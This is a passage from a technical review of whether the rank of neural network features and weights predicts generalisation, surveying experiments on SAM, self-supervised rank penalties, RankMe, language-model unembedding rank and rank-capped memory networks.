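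In deeper networks, SAM lowers the rank only partly by switching units off. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a large $\rho$ kept 77% of the units in its last block active, compared with 100% without SAM. A vision transformer lost no active units, but its attention layers added less rank at larger $\rho$. On ImageNet, SAM reduced the number of directions needed for 99% of the variance from 412 to 346 halfway through the transformer ViT-B/16. The number rose in one case: three-quarters of the way through MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention, it went from 301 to 477.

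Feature rank fell steadily as $\rho$ grew in the ResNets, while the test error fell and then rose again, so the network with the lowest rank didn't have the lowest error. Imposing a low rank directly didn't bring the same benefit as SAM. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this by training a model to match images with captions and forcing the last layer of both encoders through a narrow bottleneck. The error fell from 23.3% to 22.7% in one direction of matching and rose from 22.2% to 22.9% in the other. SAM lowered the two errors by 4.7 and 3.0 points. The bottleneck restricts only the last layer, so the test doesn't rule out a benefit from low rank in other layers.

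### Penalties that hold the rank up

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels, often by rewarding matching features for two altered versions of the same image. A network can match them perfectly by giving every image identical features. One way to avoid this is to use a contrastive loss, which pushes the features of different images apart. Another is to penalise features that spread over too few directions.

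*Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) compares three such penalties in a small vision transformer. VCReg keeps each unit's variance high and the correlations between units low. SIGReg pushes the features towards a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, and RDMReg pushes them towards a related distribution with no negative values. All the networks in this table also learned to predict the features of hidden parts of the image. Rank is the effective rank of the projector's 256 outputs, and accuracy is that of a linear classifier on the frozen features. Both are averages over five seeds.

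| How the network matches two versions | Penalty | Effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | None | 164.5 | 38.7% |
| Squared difference | SIGReg | 9.4 | 49.2% |
| Contrastive | None | 167.7 | 51.6% |
| Contrastive | SIGReg | 87.5 | 55.0% |
| Contrastive | RDMReg | 109.8 | 55.1% |
| Contrastive | VCReg | 248.4 | 51.1% |

VCReg was the only regulariser that raised the rank, bringing it almost to the maximum, but accuracy did not improve. SIGReg lowered the rank in both settings, even though its target distribution has full rank, and accuracy rose. Giakoumoglou and colleagues attribute the rank of 9.4 to a penalty too weak to counteract the squared-difference loss. Strengthening the penalty raised the rank but reduced accuracy.

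The paper's text describes the network in the first row as collapsed to a low rank, as its theory predicts, but its table gives that network one of the higher ranks. If the table is wrong, SIGReg may not have lowered the rank in that setting. This discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison with the contrastive loss. As with RankMe, the ranks were measured on the projector's outputs, so the penalties may have affected the rank of the classifier's input features differently.

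## Does rank predict how well a network generalises?

Rank predicts generalisation only among networks that closely resemble one another, and the direction of the relationship changes between settings. Higher accuracy often accompanies lower feature rank in classifiers tested on the classes they trained on, but higher feature rank in networks whose features must be useful for later tasks. Neither pattern is dependable, and two studies from October 2026 describe networks whose feature rank rose while they got worse.

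### Adding linear layers

Huh and colleagues ran the most direct experiment in favour of low rank. They replaced the weight matrices of an image classifier with products of several matrices. This adds depth without changing what the network can compute, so any change in accuracy has to come from the way it trains. If depth favours low feature rank, the extra matrices should lower the rank.

The network had four convolutional and two fully connected layers. In the table, "×4" means that four matrices replace each one. The other rows add a penalty to the loss, and the last two combine both methods. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

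| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 57.0 |
| Penalty on effective rank | 86.9 | 57.2 |
| Penalty on the nuclear norm | 87.0 | 58.1 |
| Penalty on stable rank | 87.6 | 58.3 |
| Penalty on the sum of absolute weights | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| Added layers, ×2 | 89.1 | 61.2 |
| Added layers, ×4 | 89.0 | 63.5 |
| Added layers, ×8 | 88.0 | 61.5 |
| Added layers, ×2, and penalty on squared weights | 89.6 | 61.1 |
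| Added layers, ×2, and penalty on absolute weights | 89.7 | 63.3 |

The ×4 network gained 6.5 points on CIFAR-100. It overfitted less than the original network and, unlike the original, had features whose singular values were mostly close to zero.

The penalties helped much less. The one aimed most directly at effective rank gained 0.2 points on CIFAR-100. The most successful one, on the absolute values of the weights, encourages zero weights rather than low rank. A penalty on the squared weights should further lower the rank of a product of two weight matrices, but it left the ×2 network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 almost unchanged.

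Huh and colleagues suggest that added layers work better because they combine the bias of gradient descent with the bias of the architecture. Low rank may account for only part of the gain, since the extra matrices also change the size and direction of every training step. The published accuracies are the best reached on the test set at any point in training, which inflates all of them.

The gains shrank in deeper networks. On ImageNet, doubling the matrices added 1.8 points to AlexNet, which has 8 layers, 0.9 to ResNet-10 and 0.4 to ResNet-18. From ResNet-34 on, the expanded networks did worse than the originals. This fits the idea that a deep network already has as much low-rank bias as the task can use, and that more of it reduces accuracy. Greater difficulty in training would also produce this pattern.

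### A generalisation bound built on feature rank

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* provides a theoretical argument for low feature rank. For a fully connected network trained on $n$ examples, it bounds the generalisation gap, the difference between test loss and training loss, by roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{L}(d_l+d_{l-1})\,r_{l-1}}$$

where $d_l$ is the width of layer $l$ and $r_{l-1}$ is a smoothed count of the directions in the features that enter it. (The full statement has constants and logarithmic factors, and a version that needs only the training sample rests on an extra condition that remains unproved in general.)

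The sum resembles a count of parameters. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If the incoming features occupy only 10 directions, the layer's effect on the data depends only on where it sends those 10, which takes 10 × 1,000 numbers to describe. The 10 directions were also learned in training, and specifying them takes about 10 × 1,000 more, so the layer counts as about 20,000 parameters instead of a million.

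This rank counts the directions above a cut-off after scaling them by the size of the weights, so it can fall even if the features do not change. The scaling makes sense in a bound because a direction matters only if a change along it can noticeably change the output.

In the CIFAR-10 measurements, the generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error, and the complexity is the whole sum under the square root, before division by $n$.

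| Network | Gap, in points | Complexity, in millions | Rank of the input images | Rank of the last features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 384 | 8 |
| ResNet-32 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 384 | 8 |
| ResNet-44 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 17 | 8 |
| ResNet-56 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 0 | 8 |
| ResNet-74 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 8 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 0 | 8 |

The fall in rank from 384 to 0 comes from the weight norms and the cut-off, which was chosen separately for each network to make the bound as small as possible. The images' own rank cannot have changed, because all six networks received the same images.

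The ranks of 384 and 8 are the highest that the study's method could return, so the true ranks may be larger. To save memory, the study estimated the rank of each large feature matrix after randomly compressing it to an eighth of its dimensions, which reduced the images from 3,072 dimensions to 384 and the last features from 64 to 8. The table therefore can't show whether the rank of the last features changes with depth.

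The complexity tracks the generalisation gap fairly closely across these networks, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But the networks differ mainly in depth, and the number of layers correlates with the gap slightly more strongly, at −0.94.

On MNIST, where the study varied the width instead, the relationship disappeared. As the width of the later layers rose from 64 to 4,096 units, the complexity fell steadily from 64 million to 48 million, while the gap varied between 1.6 and 2.2 points without a trend. The rank correlation between the complexity and the gap was −0.07. The rank of the features entering the final layer stayed between 12 and 14 at every width.

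The bound is also too large to guarantee anything for these networks. With the constants set to 1, it is about 7 for ResNet-110 and 28 for the widest MNIST network, while a gap in error rate can't exceed 1. It is much smaller than older bounds (the one based on VC dimension, a classical measure of capacity, is about 600 for the same MNIST network), but it doesn't yet explain why the actual gap is 2 points.

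### Higher rank and transfer

Researchers judge self-supervised networks by how well a simple classifier performs on their features. Garrido and colleagues argue that a high rank helps here. A linear layer can't raise the rank of its input by more than one. Suppose that $Y$ is the table of correct answers, with one row per example, and that $P$ is the best prediction a linear layer can make with rank $R$. Then

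$$\|Y-P\|_F^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{r>R}\sigma_r^2(Y)$$

so every direction of $Y$ beyond the first $R$ remains as error. For 1,000 equally common classes, $Y$ has 1,000 equal singular values, and features of rank 100 leave at least 90% of its squared size unexplained.

Classification is less demanding than this, because the right class only has to get the highest score. Features at a thousand points around a circle have rank 2, and a linear classifier can still separate all thousand classes. For classification, the paper's proposition is therefore limited to the claim that the highest possible training accuracy increases with rank and levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes.

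Garrido and colleagues tested this by evaluating 110 models from five self-supervised methods on eleven datasets. Within each method, a higher effective rank, measured by RankMe, generally went with better accuracy. They describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient, and warn against comparing different methods by rank. On StanfordCars, the best VICReg network did not have the highest rank, and some full-rank solutions were degenerate.

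Choosing training settings by RankMe, which needs no labels, worked almost as well as choosing them with labels. Across settings such as the learning rate and the weights of the loss terms, the model with the highest RankMe was on average less than half a point below the one that ImageNet's labels would have selected. The gap was sometimes larger. When the contrastive method SimCLR was trained on iNaturalist, a dataset of plants and animals, choosing its temperature by RankMe gave an accuracy of 27.1% instead of 28.6%, and the very highest ranks had to be excluded by hand.

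The result partly carried over to speech. *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank* (2024) reports strong evidence of a positive correlation between feature rank and performance on four tasks in HuBERT, a self-supervised speech model. The comparison pooled checkpoints from different stages of training, and checkpoints trained for longer tend to have both higher rank and better performance, so some of the correlation may only reflect training time. *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) points out that earlier work on speech had not compared rank with the pre-training loss, so we don't know whether rank adds any information beyond the loss, which every training run already produces.

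*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) weakened the case for rank with a broader test, comparing several such measures, including RankMe and stable rank, on 260 vision models and six datasets. How well each measure predicted accuracy depended on the architecture and the training objective. The most reliable was intrinsic dimension, which the paper estimates from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. Intrinsic dimension can differ greatly from rank. For example, points along a tightly coiled wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but can have a high rank because they spread over many perpendicular directions.

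Arputharaj and colleagues suggest that rank detects collapse well but measures quality poorly, because it counts every strong direction whether or not it helps to distinguish the classes. They also measured rank on the features people use in practice, whereas Garrido and colleagues measured it on the projector's outputs, so the two studies tested slightly different quantities.

### Feature rank that rises as the network gets worse

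*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) follows individual networks through training instead of comparing finished ones. The networks are small vision transformers trained with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method that uses the SIGReg penalty described in the previous section. The images are synthetic and generated from three known quantities, two that set the shape of a pattern and one that sets its energy. At every checkpoint, Kakati measured how well a linear readout could recover these quantities from the frozen features.

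In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the readout's accuracy rose, then dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak. The training loss kept falling during the drop. In all 13 declining runs that Kakati examined closely, RankMe was higher at the end than before the drop, and it was still higher in 11 after he subtracted the mean. Each of these networks lost one particular combination of the three quantities and kept the others.

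In every declining run, the checkpoint with the highest RankMe came at or after the start of the decline. Choosing that checkpoint typically lost 0.21 in the readout's $R^2$ (the share of variance it explains), the same as taking the final checkpoint.

Part of the rise in rank came from the mean feature vector, the strongest direction in these networks. As its share shrank, the remaining spectrum looked more even. The decline may be specific to this setting. It disappeared when the two training views of an image shared their shape only partly, and a masked autoencoder, a different kind of self-supervised network, did not decline on the same images. Still, this setting shows that a rising feature rank does not guarantee that a network is keeping what it has learned.

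Language models can show the same mismatch between rank and generalisation. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, in several ways meant to damage it and measured its final-layer features on 256 held-out texts. The most damaged model, trained repeatedly on the same eight examples, had the highest feature rank, which is usually interpreted as a sign of richer features. Its held-out loss rose from 2.53 to 4.43, while its entropy rank on singular values, with centring, rose from 813 to 878 and its entropy rank on squared singular values rose from 175 to 329.

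A learning rate 15 times too high also damaged the model, raising the loss to 3.15, but this time the centred entropy rank on singular values fell. In a related set of runs, the uncentred measure rose in two of three seeds. A monitor that flags only falling rank would therefore miss the first kind of damage and, if it used the uncentred measure, often the second.

A low rank can also be normal. In the middle layer of the undamaged model, one direction held 99.5% of the variance, so the entropy rank computed from squared singular values was 1.06 out of 1,024. The entropy rank computed from the unsquared singular values of the same features was about 120.

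Wang also tried to fix the monitor by having it raise an alarm when rank rose or fell by a large amount. It detected all three kinds of damage in the test, and the direction of the change helped identify which kind had occurred. But it gave an earlier warning than the held-out loss in only one of nine comparisons, by ten training steps, and it produced false alarms on healthy runs.

### Reinforcement learning and changing tasks

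Kumar and colleagues had linked falling feature rank to worse play in reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) re-examined this link in offline reinforcement learning, where the network learns from a fixed record of past play. It covered Atari games, the small diagnostic problems in bsuite, and the three-dimensional environments of DeepMind Lab.

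One study found a direct association between feature rank and performance only in restricted cases, and the association disappeared in wider sweeps over training settings. This would be expected if a setting such as the learning rate affects both quantities, because they can move together in a narrow sweep, but a wider sweep also varies settings that change one without the other. The study identifies several such confounders and describes conclusions drawn under simple assumptions as potentially "highly misleading".

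It also disputes Kumar and colleagues' explanation for the collapse in rank. Bootstrapping, which means training on targets from an earlier copy of the network, is not enough by itself to explain it.

In continual learning, a network learns a sequence of tasks, and many networks gradually lose the ability to learn new ones, a problem known as loss of plasticity. According to Wang's summary of this literature, which includes work by Dohare and colleagues in 2024, feature rank falls as plasticity is lost. Joudaki and colleagues' theory of how compressed features can trap gradient descent gives a reason to expect this. But the falling rank and the loss of plasticity may have a common cause, such as units that stop responding, which lowers the feature rank and removes the gradients needed for new learning.

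### Rare classes and unused features

A preference for strong directions can hurt even on a fixed task. Suppose 95% of the examples belong to one class and 5% to another, and a model has a loss of 0.1 on the common class and 2.0 on the rare one. The average loss over all examples is about 0.2, which looks good, but the class-balanced loss, which weights the classes equally, is 1.05.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, analyse this situation for data drawn from a mixture of normal distributions. As in the two-direction model of the earlier sections, gradient descent learns the dominant directions of the data first, while a simplified Muon learns all of them at the same rate. This gives Muon a growing advantage in class-balanced loss early in training, even when gradient descent uses normalised steps. Extra linear layers strengthen the effect.

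Their experiments with Muon, Shampoo and other optimisers on imbalanced datasets agree with the theory. The connection to rank is indirect. Learning the weak directions sooner keeps the weight rank higher early in training, but the benefit comes from the directions that identify the rare class. Adding the same number of random directions would raise the rank as much without helping.

A network can also ignore useful features that are not rare. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) study networks whose output depends on only a few directions of the input, although the remaining directions contain enough information to classify well. To test for this, they combine image A's part in the few chosen directions with image B's part in all the others. If the network labels the combined image as it would label A, it is using only the chosen directions.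 Networks trained on photographs, including a dataset of land and water birds, behaved this way.

They also prove an extreme version. Suppose that one input coordinate separates two classes with a straight boundary, and that other coordinates separate them equally well but only with curved boundaries. Under their conditions, a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer ends up depending on the first coordinate alone. All its hidden units become copies of two units, so the feature rank is at most 2. Test accuracy doesn't suffer as long as new data resemble the training data, but it falls when something disturbs that coordinate.

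To recover the unused features, Morwani and colleagues removed from the inputs the directions that earlier networks relied on, then trained further networks on what remained. Combining the networks made predictions significantly more robust to random noise. In this case the low rank is harmful, but the harm can't be detected from accuracy on the ordinary test set.

### A controlled test in 108 language models

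Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, studied the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weight matrix that turns a language model's final features into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Earlier studies of the Pythia models had linked a low effective rank of this matrix to poor performance, and some had treated it as the cause.

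Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters, excluding embeddings, on 8 to 128 billion tokens of text. They varied the batch size, weight decay and learning rate one at a time, and measured the entropy rank, computed from the singular values, as a share of its maximum.

Overall, models with a higher weight rank tended to have a lower loss. The exceptions were large, however. Among the 4-million-parameter models with nearly the same loss, the rank ranged from about 10% to 80% of the maximum. The individual settings explain why the overall trend is loose:

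| Change in training | Rank of the unembedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Rises in small models, falls in larger ones up to a moderate strength |
| Higher learning rate at the end of training | Rises | Rises |
| More training text | Rises | Falls |

Of these changes, only training on more text consistently raises the rank and improves the model. But every model in that comparison trained for the same number of steps, so the models trained on more text also used larger batches, which raise the rank by themselves.

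This effect of weight decay is the opposite of the one in the previous section, where decay usually lowered the weight rank. Common tokens dominate the updates to the unembedding and pull its rows in similar directions. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that decay counteracts these unbalanced updates. The rank of a particular matrix, such as the unembedding, can therefore change differently from the average rank over the network.

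They also tested the claim that low rank causes saturation, the tendency of some small language models to get worse near the end of training. Pythia-14M does this, and the rank of its unembedding drops sharply at the same time. They trained a model with the same configuration except for one change in how its attention layers connect to the rest of the network, and it showed neither the drop in rank nor the rise in loss. A third model, trained with small batches on less text, ended with a much lower rank and still did not get worse. So low rank alone is not enough to cause saturation, although rank fell gradually in this model, which may be less harmful than Pythia's sudden drop.

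Rank was no better at predicting how well the models adapted. After fine-tuning on Python code, some of the models with the highest weight rank did well and others did badly. On the original kind of text, the models with weak decay, which had the lowest rank, tended to do best even after fine-tuning. Low rank did predict one weakness, as the models with the most collapsed unembeddings lost the most performance when Kulkarni and colleagues rounded the weights to fewer bits to save memory.

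They measured the rank of the final-layer features separately. It was higher than the weight rank, varied less between models and had little relation to the weight rank. It did not reliably predict performance either. The best predictor of performance on unfamiliar text was the loss on familiar text.

The study's models are small, and rank varied less with the training settings in the larger ones. It is still the strongest evidence that rank and performance can be correlated because the training settings affect both.

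### Limiting the rank during training

The best way to test whether rank itself matters is to restrict it and keep everything else the same. Larson (2026), in *When the Gradient Sees Rank*, did this for a small network with a matrix-shaped memory. The restricted rank is that of the memory, which the network writes anew for each problem, so it is neither a feature rank nor a weight rank.

In each problem, the network receives $K$ new key-value pairs of vectors and stores them in one $d \times d$ matrix $Z$. It then has to return the value for a given key by computing $Z$ times that key. Recalling $K$ linearly independent values exactly requires $Z$ to have rank at least $K$, because the outputs of a rank-$r$ matrix span only $r$ dimensions.

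When its rank was not capped, the network learned to use more rank when it had more pairs to store. With $d=16$, the entropy rank on singular values was 2.4 for one pair, 8.2 for eight and 15.1 for sixteen. Larson then capped the rank of $Z$ throughout training. With $d=8$ and four pairs, the network gave almost no correct answers with a cap of 3, and 97% of its answers were correct with a cap of 4. An answer counted as correct if its cosine similarity with the true value was above 0.9.

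This is good causal evidence, but the threshold makes the transition look sharper than it is. If the stored values are perpendicular, a matrix of rank $k$ can reach an average cosine of at most

$$\sqrt{k/K}$$

For a cap of 3 and four pairs, the limit is 0.87, just under the threshold, so a network that spread the shortfall evenly would score almost zero even though every answer was nearly right. For a cap of 7 and eight pairs, the limit is 0.94, above the threshold. In a second task of that size, the one capped network that trained successfully reached an average cosine of 0.93, and 99.6% of its answers counted as correct.

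The missing direction reduced accuracy more when the network had to use its memory repeatedly. In this second task, the values were also keys, so answering a question could require several lookups in a row. After 21 lookups, only 6% of the capped network's answers were above the threshold, while four of five uncapped networks remained almost perfect.

Networks with enough rank could still fail. At $d=32$, networks reached 91–97% of the target rank but recalled only 41–65% of the values. Excess rank did no harm. In the lookup task, the memories of successful uncapped networks had an entropy rank of 16, twice the number of pairs. The rank was almost exactly 8 in the part of the space that held the pairs, and the rest of the space had no effect on the answers.

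All of these networks had fewer than a million parameters and used artificial data. The task in the experiment has a strict minimum rank, but few practical tasks have a known minimum rank.

### Does the rank have to match the task?

One way to reconcile the evidence is that rank helps generalisation when it matches the task rank, which broadens the condition Huh and colleagues attach to their low-rank bias. This fits the findings that their networks of intermediate depth did best, that the benefit of added layers peaked at a moderate number, and that Larson's networks used about as much rank as they had pairs to store.

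Huh and colleagues' accuracy figures give their low-rank hypothesis less support than one might expect. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so a push towards low rank should help less on CIFAR-100. Yet the ×4 network reduced error by about 15% on CIFAR-100 and 16% on CIFAR-10. The number of classes is only a rough guide to task rank, but the hypothesis is hard to test without a better one.

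A more basic problem is that the task rank describes only the outputs. Suppose that a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The output is a single number, so the task rank is 1. The function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

gives the right answer with two hidden units, whose activations on the four possible inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The feature rank is 2, and no ReLU layer with a feature rank of 1 can solve the problem. A hidden layer may therefore need more directions than the output has.

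A network can also have the right number of directions but the wrong ones, which rank can't detect. In the theorem of Morwani and colleagues, one direction is enough to separate the two classes, and the network uses almost exactly one. It is still fragile, because a second useful direction would have protected it when the first failed. In Kakati's experiments, the rank increased even though one of three useful combinations became harder to read.

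How well rank predicts generalisation also depends on the task. A classifier with fully collapsed features places all its training pictures of dogs at one point. That is ideal for telling dogs from cats, and the feature rank is as low as the classes allow, but a later layer can't use those features to tell a husky from a poodle. This dependence on the task probably explains much of the disagreement between studies of classifiers, which test the task the network trained on, and studies of self-supervised networks, which test other tasks.

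Finally, Larson's results don't support the hypothesis that too much rank is as bad as too little. Caps that made the rank too low prevented accurate recall, but the surplus rank in his uncapped networks was harmless. Too much rank could still hurt when training data are scarce or noisy, since a network might use the spare directions to memorise. A direct test would be to train networks on tasks of several known ranks, cap the feature rank at several levels for each task, and compare test accuracy. If the hypothesis is right, the best cap should rise with the task rank, and accuracy should be lower with caps above or below the best one.
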